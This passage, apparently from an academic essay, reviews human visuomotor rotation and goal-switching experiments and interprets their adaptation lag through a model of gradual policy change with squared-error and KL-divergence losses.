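A larger and more recent experiment found no such difference in final performance. Modchalingam, Ciccone and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting to visuomotor rotations in stepped increments increases implicit motor learning*, randomly assigned 105 people to three groups that all ended at a 60° rotation. One group faced the full rotation at once, one had it increase gradually over 60 reaches, and one had it increase in steps, with a full block of practice at each. *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* describes an almost identical stepped design, with rotations of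 15°, 30°, 45° and 60° and 66 reaches at each.

The participants also made some reaches without seeing the cursor. Before some of these, the experimenters told them to stop using any deliberate strategy, such as aiming to one side. Any correction that remained was implicit, meaning they made it without intending to.

| Group | Correction at the end of training | Implicit part in the last block |
|---|---|---|
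| Abrupt | 53.0° | 12.0° |
| Ramp | 50.3° | 11.2° |
| Steps | 51.8° | 22.0° |

By the end, all three groups corrected for about 86% of the rotation. The stepped group's implicit correction was about 80% larger than the abrupt group's, but the ramp group's was no different from the abrupt group's. The smaller rotation may explain the discrepancy with Kagerer and colleagues' result. Modchalingam and colleagues also told people beforehand that the cursor might behave differently and asked them to note any strategy they used, which could have helped the abrupt group.

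These results don't test the model's main prediction, which is about the loss during the change. Suppose a learner closes 20% of the remaining gap after each reach, and its loss is the square of its error in degrees. Its total loss would be about 10,000 after the jump, 2,500 with four steps of 15°, and 1,400 with the ramp. Modchalingam and colleagues compared the first three reaches with the last six. They also compared the corrections people made when they couldn't see the cursor. They didn't report total error over the whole of training, although data of this kind would be enough to calculate it.

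The difference in implicit correction is a problem for any model with a single policy and a single speed of adaptation. According to *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning*, a review of this research, deliberate strategies grow with the size of the rotation, while implicit learning stays about the same over a wide range of sizes. After a large jump, people use strategy to correct most of the error that implicit learning leaves. Implicit learning seems to go further when the rotation grows in small steps, with practice at each.

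If the rotation later disappears, people who know it has gone can drop a strategy at once, but not an implicit correction. If the figures in the table still held, the stepped group would miss by 22° on the first reach and the others by 11° or 12°. The stepped group's loss, measured as squared error, would be between three and four times the others'. A gradual change might therefore make it harder to go back to reaching without the rotation.

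Measuring only errors may also understate the loss from an abrupt change. Saijo and Gomi (2010), in *Multiple Motor Learning Strategies in Visuomotor Rotation*, found that people took longer to start moving after a sudden rotation, but not after a gradual one. They apparently did some of their adapting before they acted, like the chess player in the lag papers. This reduces the error but takes time, and an analysis of aiming angles would miss that added time.

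### When the goal itself changes

In each of these experiments, people kept the same goal throughout. They also had to discover the rotation from their own errors, so it's hard to tell how much of the lag came from not knowing what had changed and how much from being slow to adjust. An experimenter who changes the goal instead can tell people what the new goal is.

*Control Adjustment Costs Limit Goal Flexibility* (Grahek, Leng and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which people performed a single demanding task under changing goals, such as being fast or being accurate. Each goal calls for a different level of mental control, for example in how much evidence to gather before responding. People generally moved towards the right level but stopped short of it. The shortfall was larger when the goal kept switching than when it stayed fixed for a whole block. It was also larger when the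 levels for the two goals were further apart, when people had less time to adjust, and when they expected more frequent switches.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Empirical and Computational Evidence for Reconfiguration Costs During Within-Task Adjustments*, reports two experiments with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. People adjusted less when the goals varied within a block, whether the goals were set by instruction or by reward.

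Grahek and colleagues explain the shortfall by inertia: control moves gradually from its current level to the new one. An agent that closes a fixed fraction of the gap each period behaves similarly. If it closes 20% of the gap per trial and the goal switches every ten trials, it ends each stretch short of the goal by about 10% of the distance between the two goals. If the goal switches every five trials, the shortfall is 25%. Doubling the distance between the goals doubles the shortfall.

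These findings support the idea that people lag even when they know exactly what has changed. Grahek and colleagues' participants are therefore more like the agent that has partly adapted by the time it acts than the one that hasn't noticed the change.

The effect of expecting more switches could have a different explanation. An agent that can't adjust quickly does better to stay near the middle if its objective will soon switch back. Some of the shortfall may therefore be sensible preparation for the next switch rather than lost utility.

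These studies measure shortfalls in performance and levels of control, which don't translate directly into dissipated utility. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest a way to measure dissipated utility in tasks where people can think before acting. The experimenter gives people the same choices twice, once with limited time and once with as much time as they need. If people start each trial from the same policy, the average loss is D(hurried‖unhurried)/β, where the two policies are the observed choice frequencies. Suppose someone picks the better of two options 95% of the time when unhurried and 70% of the time when hurried. At β = 1, hurrying loses that person an average of 0.32 units of utility per choice. The method needs an estimate of β, but the experimenter doesn't have to replay anything backwards.

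People may also keep pursuing an old goal when they are free to choose a better one. *Investigating the Role of Representation Switching Costs in Goal Persistence Bias* reports preliminary data from 29 people who chose between competing goals, with rewards that encouraged them to switch. They tended to stay with their current goal even when it was no longer the best. When they switched, they preferred a goal that used the same rule for choosing actions as their current one. This preference was stronger in people who found switching harder.

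People may prefer a familiar rule because they avoid large changes of policy, as the lag model assumes. The preference could equally reflect a fixed penalty for loading a new rule, which people avoid when the rule stays the same. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by varying how much the rules differ. A fixed penalty would be the same for every new rule, while the KL penalty would grow with the difference.
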